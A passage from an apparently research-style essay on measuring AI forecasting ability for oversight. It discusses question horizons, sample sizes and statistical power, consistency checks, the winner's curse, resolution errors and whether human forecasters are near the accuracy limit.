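| 180 days | Day 60 | Day 240 | Day 260 | 410 days |
| 730 days | Day 60 | Day 790 | Day 810 | 960 days |

If the researchers change their method after seeing the scores, they have to start again with new questions. In three years they could complete nine rounds if the questions take 30 days to resolve, four if they take 180 days, or one if they take 730 days.

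Other models improve while a test runs. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, estimates that frontier models gain about 0.9 points a month on the platform's peer score, and that GPT-5.1 is about 16 points better than GPT-4o. At that pace, the newest model would be about 3 points ahead of the tested one when the 30-day scores arrived, 8 when the 180-day scores arrived and 24 when the 730-day scores arrived.

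A late score still shows how well the method worked on the old model, but a developer needs to know whether it works on the current one, which may be better both at forecasting and at predicting what the human labellers would say. Old systems can also become impossible to rerun. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wanted to test the system Halawi and colleagues had described earlier that year, but couldn't reproduce it because the Google News interface it used had changed.

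Researchers should record two-year forecasts alongside the 30-day ones, since this takes little extra work. But the two-year forecasts will resolve too late to inform any decision about the model that made them.

### What short questions reward

Suppose a test asks whether various governments will fall. Half are stable, with a 1% chance of falling in any month, and half are fragile, with a 3% chance. One forecaster always predicts no change. Another knows how often governments fall on average. A third understands what makes a government fragile and can tell the two kinds apart.

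| | 30 days | 180 days | 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stable government falls | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Chance that a fragile government falls | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Expected Brier score, no change | 0.0200 | 0.113 | 0.366 |
| Expected Brier score, average rate | 0.0196 | 0.100 | 0.232 |
| Expected Brier score, telling them apart | 0.0195 | 0.097 | 0.209 |

At 30 days, the forecaster who understands fragility scores 0.0001 better than the one who knows only the average rate, a difference no realistic test could detect. At 730 days, the same understanding gives an advantage of 0.023, about 230 times as large.

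Real short-term questions are less extreme, because people write them about events that seem likely to happen soon, but base rates still matter. In Bosse and colleagues' test, 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 0.29 every time would have scored about 0.207. That is about two-fifths of the improvement from an uninformed forecaster's 0.25 to GPT-5's score. The rest must have come from something specific to the questions, which could have been recent news as easily as judgment.

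News can greatly improve a model's forecasts, but it can also make them worse. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, removing web search from one system in a live test made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (lower is better). *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding news articles improved models' forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest reports.

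Rules of thumb that work on short questions may also mislead on long ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of the rule that things change more slowly than one thinks, which is good advice for the next few months but may be bad for the next ten years. A model trained on the outcomes of short questions would learn this rule and score better for it on tests that use short questions.

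Overseeing an AI system often requires judgment that questions that resolve soon barely test. Someone reviewing a proposed change to a power grid needs to know what effects it will have, perhaps years later. There may be no recent news about the change and no similar cases to give a base rate.

### What is known about accuracy by horizon

In the best-known comparison, by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters were as accurate 300 days before a question resolved as regular forecasters were at 60 days. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a different version, from a popular book on the same research, in which superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters at 100. In either version, superforecasters did at least as well as regular forecasters who had more than six months of additional news.

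Part of this advantage may come from teamwork. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* explains that the organizers put each year's top performers in elite teams. Most of the questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. Kokotajlo warns that the comparison might not hold for other subjects, since information about the weather is useful for days and information about the climate for decades. Kokotajlo also notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. The superforecasters' records therefore don't establish that they are the best available forecasters that far ahead, so it is unclear whom a model would have to beat.

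The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence about forecasts made two to three years ahead. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

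On these questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than experts forecasting in their own fields. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

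The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A three-year horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that causal understanding will help answer a question. Researchers also have to choose questions where the current trend could plausibly break, and should include both rules as baselines in any test.

AI was one area where progress was faster than people expected. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to what happened, against 24.6% for the experts. A student trained on the superforecasters' labels could have improved on them considerably here. But four closely related outcomes provide little evidence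 about forecasting in general. On the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, the superforecasters were closer than the experts.

FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Picking the most accurate short-term forecasters therefore wouldn't have settled the disagreement about those risks. Short-term accuracy may still turn out to be useful for judging long-term forecasts, since nobody yet knows which of those forecasts were right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

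For AI models, the evidence covers much shorter periods. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) compared models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Kalshi at several times before each event. Some leading models beat the market well in advance, but the market overtook them as resolution approached. The researchers attribute this to traders taking in breaking news faster, which fits the idea that a model's judgment matters more when there is less news to find.

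However, the models had received the market prices, so their early lead may reflect small corrections to the price. About 76% of the events were sports, which makes the result a poor guide to politics. Averaged over all horizons, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference too small to separate them. Yang and colleagues also caution against comparing raw Brier scores across horizons, because an event becomes easier to predict as it gets closer. They use the market's score at each time to measure difficulty. An elicitation test could use human forecasts from the same date for this purpose.

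A laboratory result suggests that models might simulate people more at longer horizons. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued a series of numbers, a task taken from an earlier experiment with people. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational forecasts one step ahead, but showed the same biases as people further ahead. If current models do this with real events, a method could pass a test on 30-day questions and still bring out human errors on two-year questions. The models are old and the task is artificial, so the result is mainly a reason to check whether current models show the same pattern.

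No published study appears to compare current models with people on questions that take years to resolve. The Metaculus Cup runs for only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over longer periods, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

### Conditional and causal questions

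A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the opposition wins the next election. These questions are closer to oversight than ordinary ones, since a reviewer wants to know what will happen if a plan goes ahead. Astral Codex Ten describes a test that FRI had run about a year earlier, in which models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to understand the concept fully. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought models were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but they were still preparing a benchmark to measure it. The account includes no scores, so it is weak evidence about how large the difference was.

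Conditional questions also resolve less often. If each condition has a 20% chance of happening, researchers need about 500 questions to get 100 they can score.

A correct conditional forecast may still be the wrong answer to a causal question. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being weak on election day, and the opposition wins 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being weak a year later, and a strong one has a 20% chance. The best forecast of a weak economy next year is then 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. The winner has no effect on the economy in this example, but a forecaster gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by giving these two numbers.

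The same thing can happen when people review plans. If reviewers approve only plans that look safe, a model can correctly forecast few accidents among approved plans without knowing whether approval would make a particular plan safer. Researchers can remove the problem by using a lottery to decide whether the condition happens, but nobody would use one to decide whether to carry out a dangerous plan.

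Astral Codex Ten suggests asking a model for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances, such as the state of the economy and whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but feasible for a model. If the forecast still depends on the election when the other circumstances are the same, the difference is closer to a causal effect. That estimate could still be wrong if the list leaves out something important. Most of the combinations will also never occur, so most of the forecasts will never resolve.

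Simulated worlds can supply the missing outcomes. FRI is using Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to observe the causal effects directly. They can also simulate centuries quickly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is another benchmark set in a simulated world. These tests could show whether a model that handles ordinary questions well also handles conditional and causal ones. They would be less useful for testing elicitation, because a model has read very little about any particular simulated world, compared with real elections, and may have no relevant knowledge to draw out.

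### Backtests, intermediate questions and later prices

Researchers could avoid waiting for real events by using an older model. If a model's training ended in mid-2022, they could compare it today with the people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on questions up to three years ahead. But there is a risk of leakage, and the model would be several generations old. If the best forecasts it could be made to give were no better than the human ones, researchers would learn nothing about a stronger model. The comparison would also be limited to 38 resolved questions.

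Another substitute is to break a long-term question into steps that resolve sooner. For a new reactor design to supply power by 2032, for example, the company might need a licence by 2027, funding by 2028 and a finished prototype by 2030. Bosse and colleagues found that answering subquestions first improved a system's Brier score on a set of questions from 0.141 to 0.132. Their experiment does not show that the outcomes of subquestions can replace the outcome of the original question.

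Small errors in the steps can add up. Suppose a project has to pass five stages, each with a 90% chance of success if it passed the one before. Its overall chance of success is 59%. A model that gives each stage 95% will put the overall chance at 77%. The model's excess loss on each stage is only 0.0025, which a short test could easily miss, but its excess loss on the final question is 0.034. A model can also forecast every step correctly and still be wrong about how the steps affect the final result.

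Researchers could instead score today's forecast against the market price in three months. The later price reflects three more months of news, so it should usually be closer to the outcome than today's price. But it is still a human opinion, so a model that predicts what traders will think can outscore one that forecasts the event better, as in Levy's experiment with Polymarket prices.

Researchers at Metaculus ran into a similar problem when they optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 to make the model's forecasts agree with the community's. The new prompt beat the original when they scored it against the community prediction, but on about 350 live questions it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Forecasts can therefore get worse even as their score for agreement improves, though this result doesn't prove that agreement with people caused the decline. *AI forecasting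 in 2026* lists several untested explanations, including outdated community predictions.

Later prices are more useful for checking disagreements between a model and the market. If a model forecasts 0.60 when the price is 0.80, and prices in such cases repeatedly move towards the model's forecasts, those forecasts probably reflected something the earlier prices did not. If prices don't move, the test doesn't show which was right, since the market price may still be wrong.

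### Consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tried to predict forecasters' accuracy without using outcomes or prices at all. They gave models groups of logically related questions and measured how far the answers contradicted one another. Their ten checks included these:

- **Negation.** The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1.
- **Conditional.** The probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, should equal the probability of both.
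- **Or.** The probability that at least one of two events happens can't be lower than either event's own probability or higher than their sum.

One measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happened. For the negation check, if a is the forecast for an event and b is the forecast for its opposite, the violation is

−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

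Forecasts of 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for its negation have a violation of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but their violation is about 0.057, because a bettor loses more from an error near 0 or 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs built from questions on forecasting platforms.

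The researchers then compared the violations with Brier scores on two sets of questions, one from Metaculus and Manifold and one generated from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted Brier scores perfectly, and 0 would mean the two had no linear relationship.

| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
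| Conditional with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second, statistical measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional checks were among the best predictors on both sets. The negative figures mean that, on the news questions, forecasters who did better on negation tended to have worse Brier scores.

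The highest correlation, 0.92, overstates how useful the method would be, because it is the best of 40 across ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions. The combined figures are a fairer guide. Part of the relationship is due to general ability, since better models are usually both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was a better predictor, but only slightly better on the betting measure. The comparison also covered only a few models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

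Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. One system asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent with each other. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks or on Brier scores. Consistency is therefore a poor target for training, even if it has some value as a measurement.

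Checking forecasts for consistency may also become less informative as models improve. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. If nearly all forecasters pass the checks, the checks can't identify the best ones.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues hoped to use consistency to evaluate forecasts when waiting for outcomes is impractical, and released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. But they measured the correlations between consistency and accuracy on questions that resolved between May and August 2024, so finding out whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years will take years. Even if the correlation were strong, the checks would not test whether a model is simulating human judgment, since a model can imitate people consistently.

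## How much information one resolution carries

A single outcome can favour the worse of two forecasts, and it is especially weak evidence when the forecasts are close. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.70, another gives it 0.60, and one of these is the true probability. The outcome will favour the worse forecast 30% of the time if the true probability is 0.70, and 60% of the time if it is 0.60.

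A researcher who started with even odds on which of the two forecasts was right should move to 54% in favour of 0.70 after a Yes and 43% after a No. On average, this resolution provides about 0.008 bits of information about which forecast was right, compared with one bit from a fair coin toss.

### The number of independent questions

Suppose a perfect forecaster always reports the true probability p, and a rival is always off by d. If X is the outcome (1 or 0), the rival's Brier score on a question is worse by

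(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X)

The average of X is p, so the last term averages zero and the expected difference is d². The standard deviation of X is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation of the difference is 2d√(p(1 − p)). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the expected difference is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large.

Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. By convention, a difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 of these reduced standard deviations from zero. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power), the expected difference has to be 0.84 larger still, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

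n = 2.8² × 4p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

| Rival's error (d) | Expected Brier difference | Questions needed if p = 0.5 | Questions needed if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 196 | 125 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 784 | 502 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 2,007 |

Halving the error requires four times as many questions. The formula roughly agrees with FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, which says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

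Many forecasting studies have been much smaller. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The models beat a forecaster who always answers 50%, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's. But on 31 toss-up questions, a forecaster who gave the true probabilities would have only about a 9% chance of scoring significantly better than one who was always off by 10 percentage points. The study is therefore decent evidence that the models had some forecasting skill, but very weak evidence that they equalled the crowd.

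*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) makes the same criticism of the study. It gives the example of a 50-question tournament, in which a forecaster with an average error of 6.5 percentage points would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. That figure comes from a simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Bosse, 2023), which drew true probabilities at random, added noise to create worse forecasters, and compared their logarithmic scores. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster's lead was significant less than half the time.

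The next table, calculated from the formula, shows how far off a forecaster must be for each test to detect the error 80% of the time. It assumes toss-up questions, independent outcomes and a perfect opponent.

| Test | Questions | Smallest error usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | 0.50 |
| Bosse's simulated tournament | 50 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus' spring 2026 comparison with Pros | 99 | 0.28 |
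| Lu's comparison with experts | 157 | 0.22 |
| One ForecastBench round | 500 | 0.13 |
| Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.50 on a toss-up means forecasting a probability of 0 or 1. More predictable questions are easier to learn from, so the detectable errors would be 40% smaller on questions with a true probability of 0.9. A small test can still reveal a large difference. Lu, for example, found that frontier models were significantly worse than the experts.

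Even a large test can have too few questions to show a significant improvement once researchers divide it up. Bosse and colleagues describe the improvement from answering subquestions first as significant in their abstract. That experiment used 500 of the questions, and the new method came out ahead in 94.4% of random resamples, below the two-sided 5% standard of about 97.5%.

### When both forecasters are imperfect

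In a real test, the model's forecast and the human forecast both miss the event's true probability, p, by some amount. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with Polymarket prices, shows that the noise depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. If the forecasts are b and f, the difference in their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 2|b − f|√(p(1 − p)), but its expected value depends on how much closer one forecast is to p than the other.

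When two forecasters are about equally wrong but disagree a lot, the difference between their scores is noisy and its expected value is small. Suppose one is off by 0.05 and the other by 0.10, each in a random direction. On toss-up questions, it takes about 1,740 resolutions to tell them apart, compared with 784 if the better one were perfect. If the errors are 0.09 and 0.10, it takes about 39,000. It takes fewer when both always err in the same direction, because the less extreme forecaster is then always nearer the truth. With errors of 0.05 and 0.10, about 350 are enough in that case.

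Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it takes about 350 questions to detect a lead of 0.02 over the market and about 1,400 to detect a lead of 0.01, if forecasts typically differ from prices by 0.15. They assume a one-sided test. The two-sided test used above would need about 440 questions for a lead of 0.02 and about 1,760 for a lead of 0.01.

In the weak-label example, people scored 0.150, the student 0.140 and the ceiling 0.130, with an irreducible uncertainty of 0.110. If the student's forecasts typically differ from people's by 0.15, detecting its lead over them takes about 780 independent questions. With that many, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.003 to 0.017. Even if the researchers knew the gap between people and the ceiling exactly, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could be from 0.15 to 0.85. Narrowing that range to between 0.4 and 0.6 would take about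 9,500 questions. A test of realistic size can therefore show that a student beat its labellers, but measuring how much of the gap it recovered takes far more questions.

### Questions that share an event

All of these numbers are for independent questions. Bosse and colleagues' test included 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. One was whether at least ten hostages would be released alive under a negotiated agreement, and another was whether enough aid trucks would be counted at the crossings in December. A ceasefire would make both more likely, so the two questions are not independent.

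If a test has m questions for each shared event, and the score differences on those questions have a correlation of r, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 questions per event and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 784 becomes about 2,270. At the same correlation, the 121 Gaza questions would carry only about as much information as nine independent ones.

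Adding questions about the same events soon helps very little. With 40 events and a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same event, a test can never provide more information than 400 independent questions would, even if software writes thousands about each event. Bosse and colleagues had a model compare pairs of questions within each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs completely different. This is evidence against near-duplicates, but two differently worded questions can still depend on the same event, such as a ceasefire.

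Sometimes one event settles every question in a set. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 questions that each ask whether a particular cardinal will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 becomes Pope. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster has the better Brier score but looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won when the forecast for each was 10%. All 100 resolutions come from a single choice of Pope, so neither the Brier scores nor the calibration results are good evidence about either forecaster.

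The correlation that matters is between score differences, not outcomes. If a student is more optimistic than people on every question connected to a ceasefire, it will tend to score better than them on all of those questions or worse on all of them. If it is more optimistic on some and less on others, much of the luck cancels out. Researchers can allow for this by grouping questions by event before seeing the results and resampling whole groups rather than single questions when calculating confidence intervals.

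### How a bet on one hidden event can win

A shared event can also make an honest forecaster score permanently worse than a gambler. Paleka and colleagues describe a game in which someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second coin will land heads two-thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, one-third of the time. Forecasters predict many tosses of the second coin before seeing any of them. The honest forecast of heads is 1/2 for every toss. One gambler bets that the hidden coin landed heads and always answers 2/3, while another bets on tails and always answers 1/3.

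| Forecast | Logarithmic score if hidden coin is heads | If it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/2 (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better, so the honest forecaster has the best average. But whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the gamblers has a better expected score. After 100 tosses, that gambler will be ahead of the honest forecaster about 96% of the time. More tosses make that gambler more likely to win, because all the tosses depend on the same hidden coin.

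Burns and colleagues' objective, which rewards confidence, and internal coherence maximization (ICM) can both push a model towards firm answers, so either could produce this kind of bet unintentionally. If the model happens to bet on the right election result, the method will seem to have brought out remarkable judgment.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a method that gambled successfully in one period will probably fail in another. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to change, so that the same election isn't undecided in more than one test.

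### The winner's curse

The more entrants a test has, the more likely the winner's score is partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.30. The most accurate forecasters never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

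The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, which meant that together they had little more chance of winning than one of them would have had alone. The less accurate contestants gave varied forecasts, and a few of them happened to err toward the actual outcomes. Suppose all 100 questions are toss-ups. A perfect forecaster always scores 0.25. A contestant who answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random has a slightly worse expected score of 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With ten such contestants, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will.

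The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, though mediocre forecasters still won more often than one would expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so mediocre ones probably win less often than they did in the simulation.

Competition can make the problem worse. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski et al. (2021) discuss a model in which forecasters who care about their rank report more extreme probabilities than they believe. They note that this also happens in practice, such as in an annual contest to predict college basketball results. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

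The curse can apply to any elicitation method, because researchers choose among methods. Suppose they test 20 methods on the 780 questions from the weak-label example, and all 20 are exactly as good as people. If luck affects each method independently, the top scorer will on average appear to beat people by about 0.007, which is most of the student's 0.010 lead. In practice, similar methods share some of their luck, so the error would be smaller. Testing the winning method again on new questions removes the problem.

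### Wrong and ambiguous resolutions

Some resolutions are wrong. Bosse and colleagues had several AI agents resolve their questions, and an expert checked a random 100 of them. The agents gave the wrong answer to two and answered two others that they should have annulled because the required data was unavailable. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% for questions written by people on Metaculus. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for another automated system.

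The agents had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. Some agents found no news reports of this and concluded that it hadn't happened, although the only reliable way to find out was to search the Treasury's database.

Random mistakes favour cautious forecasters. Suppose the best probability is 0.90, an honest forecaster reports 0.90, and an underconfident one reports 0.85:

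| Share of answers recorded the wrong way round | Share recorded as Yes | Honest forecaster's expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.0025 |
| 2% | 0.884 | 0.0009 |
| 5% | 0.860 | −0.0015 |

At 5%, the underconfident forecaster has the better expected score, and a larger test would only make this wrong result more convincing. The logarithmic score is even more sensitive to wrong resolutions. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of answers is wrong, the best response is never to report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than 2η/(1 + 2η). With 5% wrong, that means staying between 9% and 91%.

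Systematic mistakes are a greater danger for the PGR. If the same software resolves the training and test questions, the ceiling copy can learn to reproduce the software's mistakes, such as answering No whenever a search finds nothing. The student can't, because it never sees outcomes. The ceiling's score will then be too high, and the PGR will be too low.

A human check is feasible. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so 784 questions would take about 170 hours. Checking only a random sample and every question on which the software agents disagree would take less time. The agents disagreed on 131 questions in Bosse and colleagues' test, and checking those would take about 28 hours. The checker shouldn't see the forecasts, because someone who has seen them may look hardest for errors on the questions that a favoured model got wrong.

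### Are people already near the limit?

If a large, carefully resolved test finds no difference between the model and the best human forecasters, the model may have failed to improve on people, or people may already have been forecasting almost as well as possible. Part of every score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and researchers disagree about how large that part is.

Daniel Reeves thinks people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he describes a study he co-wrote in 2010 on American football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets did barely better than polls and very simple statistical models. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He says a game between two top teams is roughly a coin toss, and even a superintelligence could do little better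 than give the higher-ranked team a 60% chance. He therefore expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and far better at most other things. In a footnote, he limits this prediction to the next couple of years and says an actual superintelligence might be different.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%. He argues that the markets' improvement looked small in the 2010 study because the study compared them with models that already included the most useful facts. For sport, adding the teams' records to a model that used only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points on the study's measure of error. Markets improved on that by another 0.4 points. The film model already included the number of screens each film would open on and how often people had searched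 for it.

Alexander also considers sport a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable. In the 2010 study, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%. Metaculus' Pro Forecasters do 0.13 better than such a forecaster, mostly on geopolitical questions.

This is a good reason not to apply the results from sport to politics, but it is weaker evidence about how much improvement remains. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, so a forecaster who answered 30% every time would gain 0.04 of the 0.13. If the Pros score about 0.12, nobody knows whether the irreducible part of that score is 0.11 or 0.05.

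Alexander estimates the limit on a rough scale where professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves on the elite forecasting team Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. Alexander admits that these analogies can't settle the matter. The next improvement may not be as large as past ones.

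In an earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The claim is unverified, but if true, it would suggest that market prices leave a lot of room for improvement. The winner's curse applies to traders too, since people mostly hear about the ones with spectacular results.

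The two positions are partly compatible, because the limit on accuracy depends on what the forecaster knows. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, criticize the usual division of error into reducible and irreducible parts for this reason, and warn against declaring things unpredictable too early. People may be close to the best accuracy possible for someone who has read a few news articles, while a model that reads everything published in a country's local newspapers could be more accurate. An elicitation test that gives people and the model the same documents removes this advantage, so Alexander could be right about AI forecasting in general even if such a test finds only a small gap.

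### What a null result would mean

The dispute matters only when the ceiling copy does no better than people, since a clearly better ceiling would show that there was room for improvement. If Reeves is right, researchers should expect this result even from a model with excellent judgment, because the questions leave no room to forecast better than people do. The result would then be no evidence against the elicitation method, and no reason to doubt that the model could judge code better than people. If Alexander is right, better forecasts were possible, and either the model wasn't capable of them or training on outcomes failed to bring them out. Repeating the test with stronger models would help decide between the two views. If the ceiling stays at the human score as models improve at other tasks, Reeves's explanation becomes more likely.

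Researchers need a large enough test to tell whether the ceiling is better than people. In the weak-label example, they could use 780 questions to measure the gap between people and the ceiling to within about 0.007, so the real gap could be 0.005 even if the measured gap were zero. They would need about 4,200 questions to rule out a gap larger than 0.003.

### Question sets with more signal

Some questions can't separate good forecasters from bad ones at any sample size. Bosse and colleagues mention the roll of a fair die and the price of Apple shares on a given date, since nobody should expect to beat an efficient market consistently. Games between evenly matched teams are nearly as uninformative. Removing such questions lowers the irreducible uncertainty while losing little information about skill.

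The most informative questions are those on which the student and people disagree, so researchers should identify these before any question resolves and focus on resolving them. If people are off by 0.30 on a tenth of the questions and the student is right, about 87 independent resolutions of those questions are enough to show that the student is right, even if the questions are toss-ups. Researchers would need forecasts on about 870 questions to find those 87.

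A good question set also covers many unrelated events. Lu's dataset included several yes-or-no questions about one inflation figure, such as whether it would be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. A single figure settles all of these, so they provide less information than the same number of questions about unrelated events. Ten questions on each of 200 events provide more information than 100 on each of 20. If questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.1, the first set provides as much information as about 1,050 independent questions, and the second as much as about 180.

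An average Brier score can hide skill at predicting rare events, so researchers should report those events separately. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the toss-ups will score 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups will score about 0.10, a better result because lower is better. A reviewer of AI systems may care much more about skill on the rare events, because dangerous failures are usually rare. Researchers should also include enough rare events for some to happen. At a 5% chance each, about 50 in 1,000 would.
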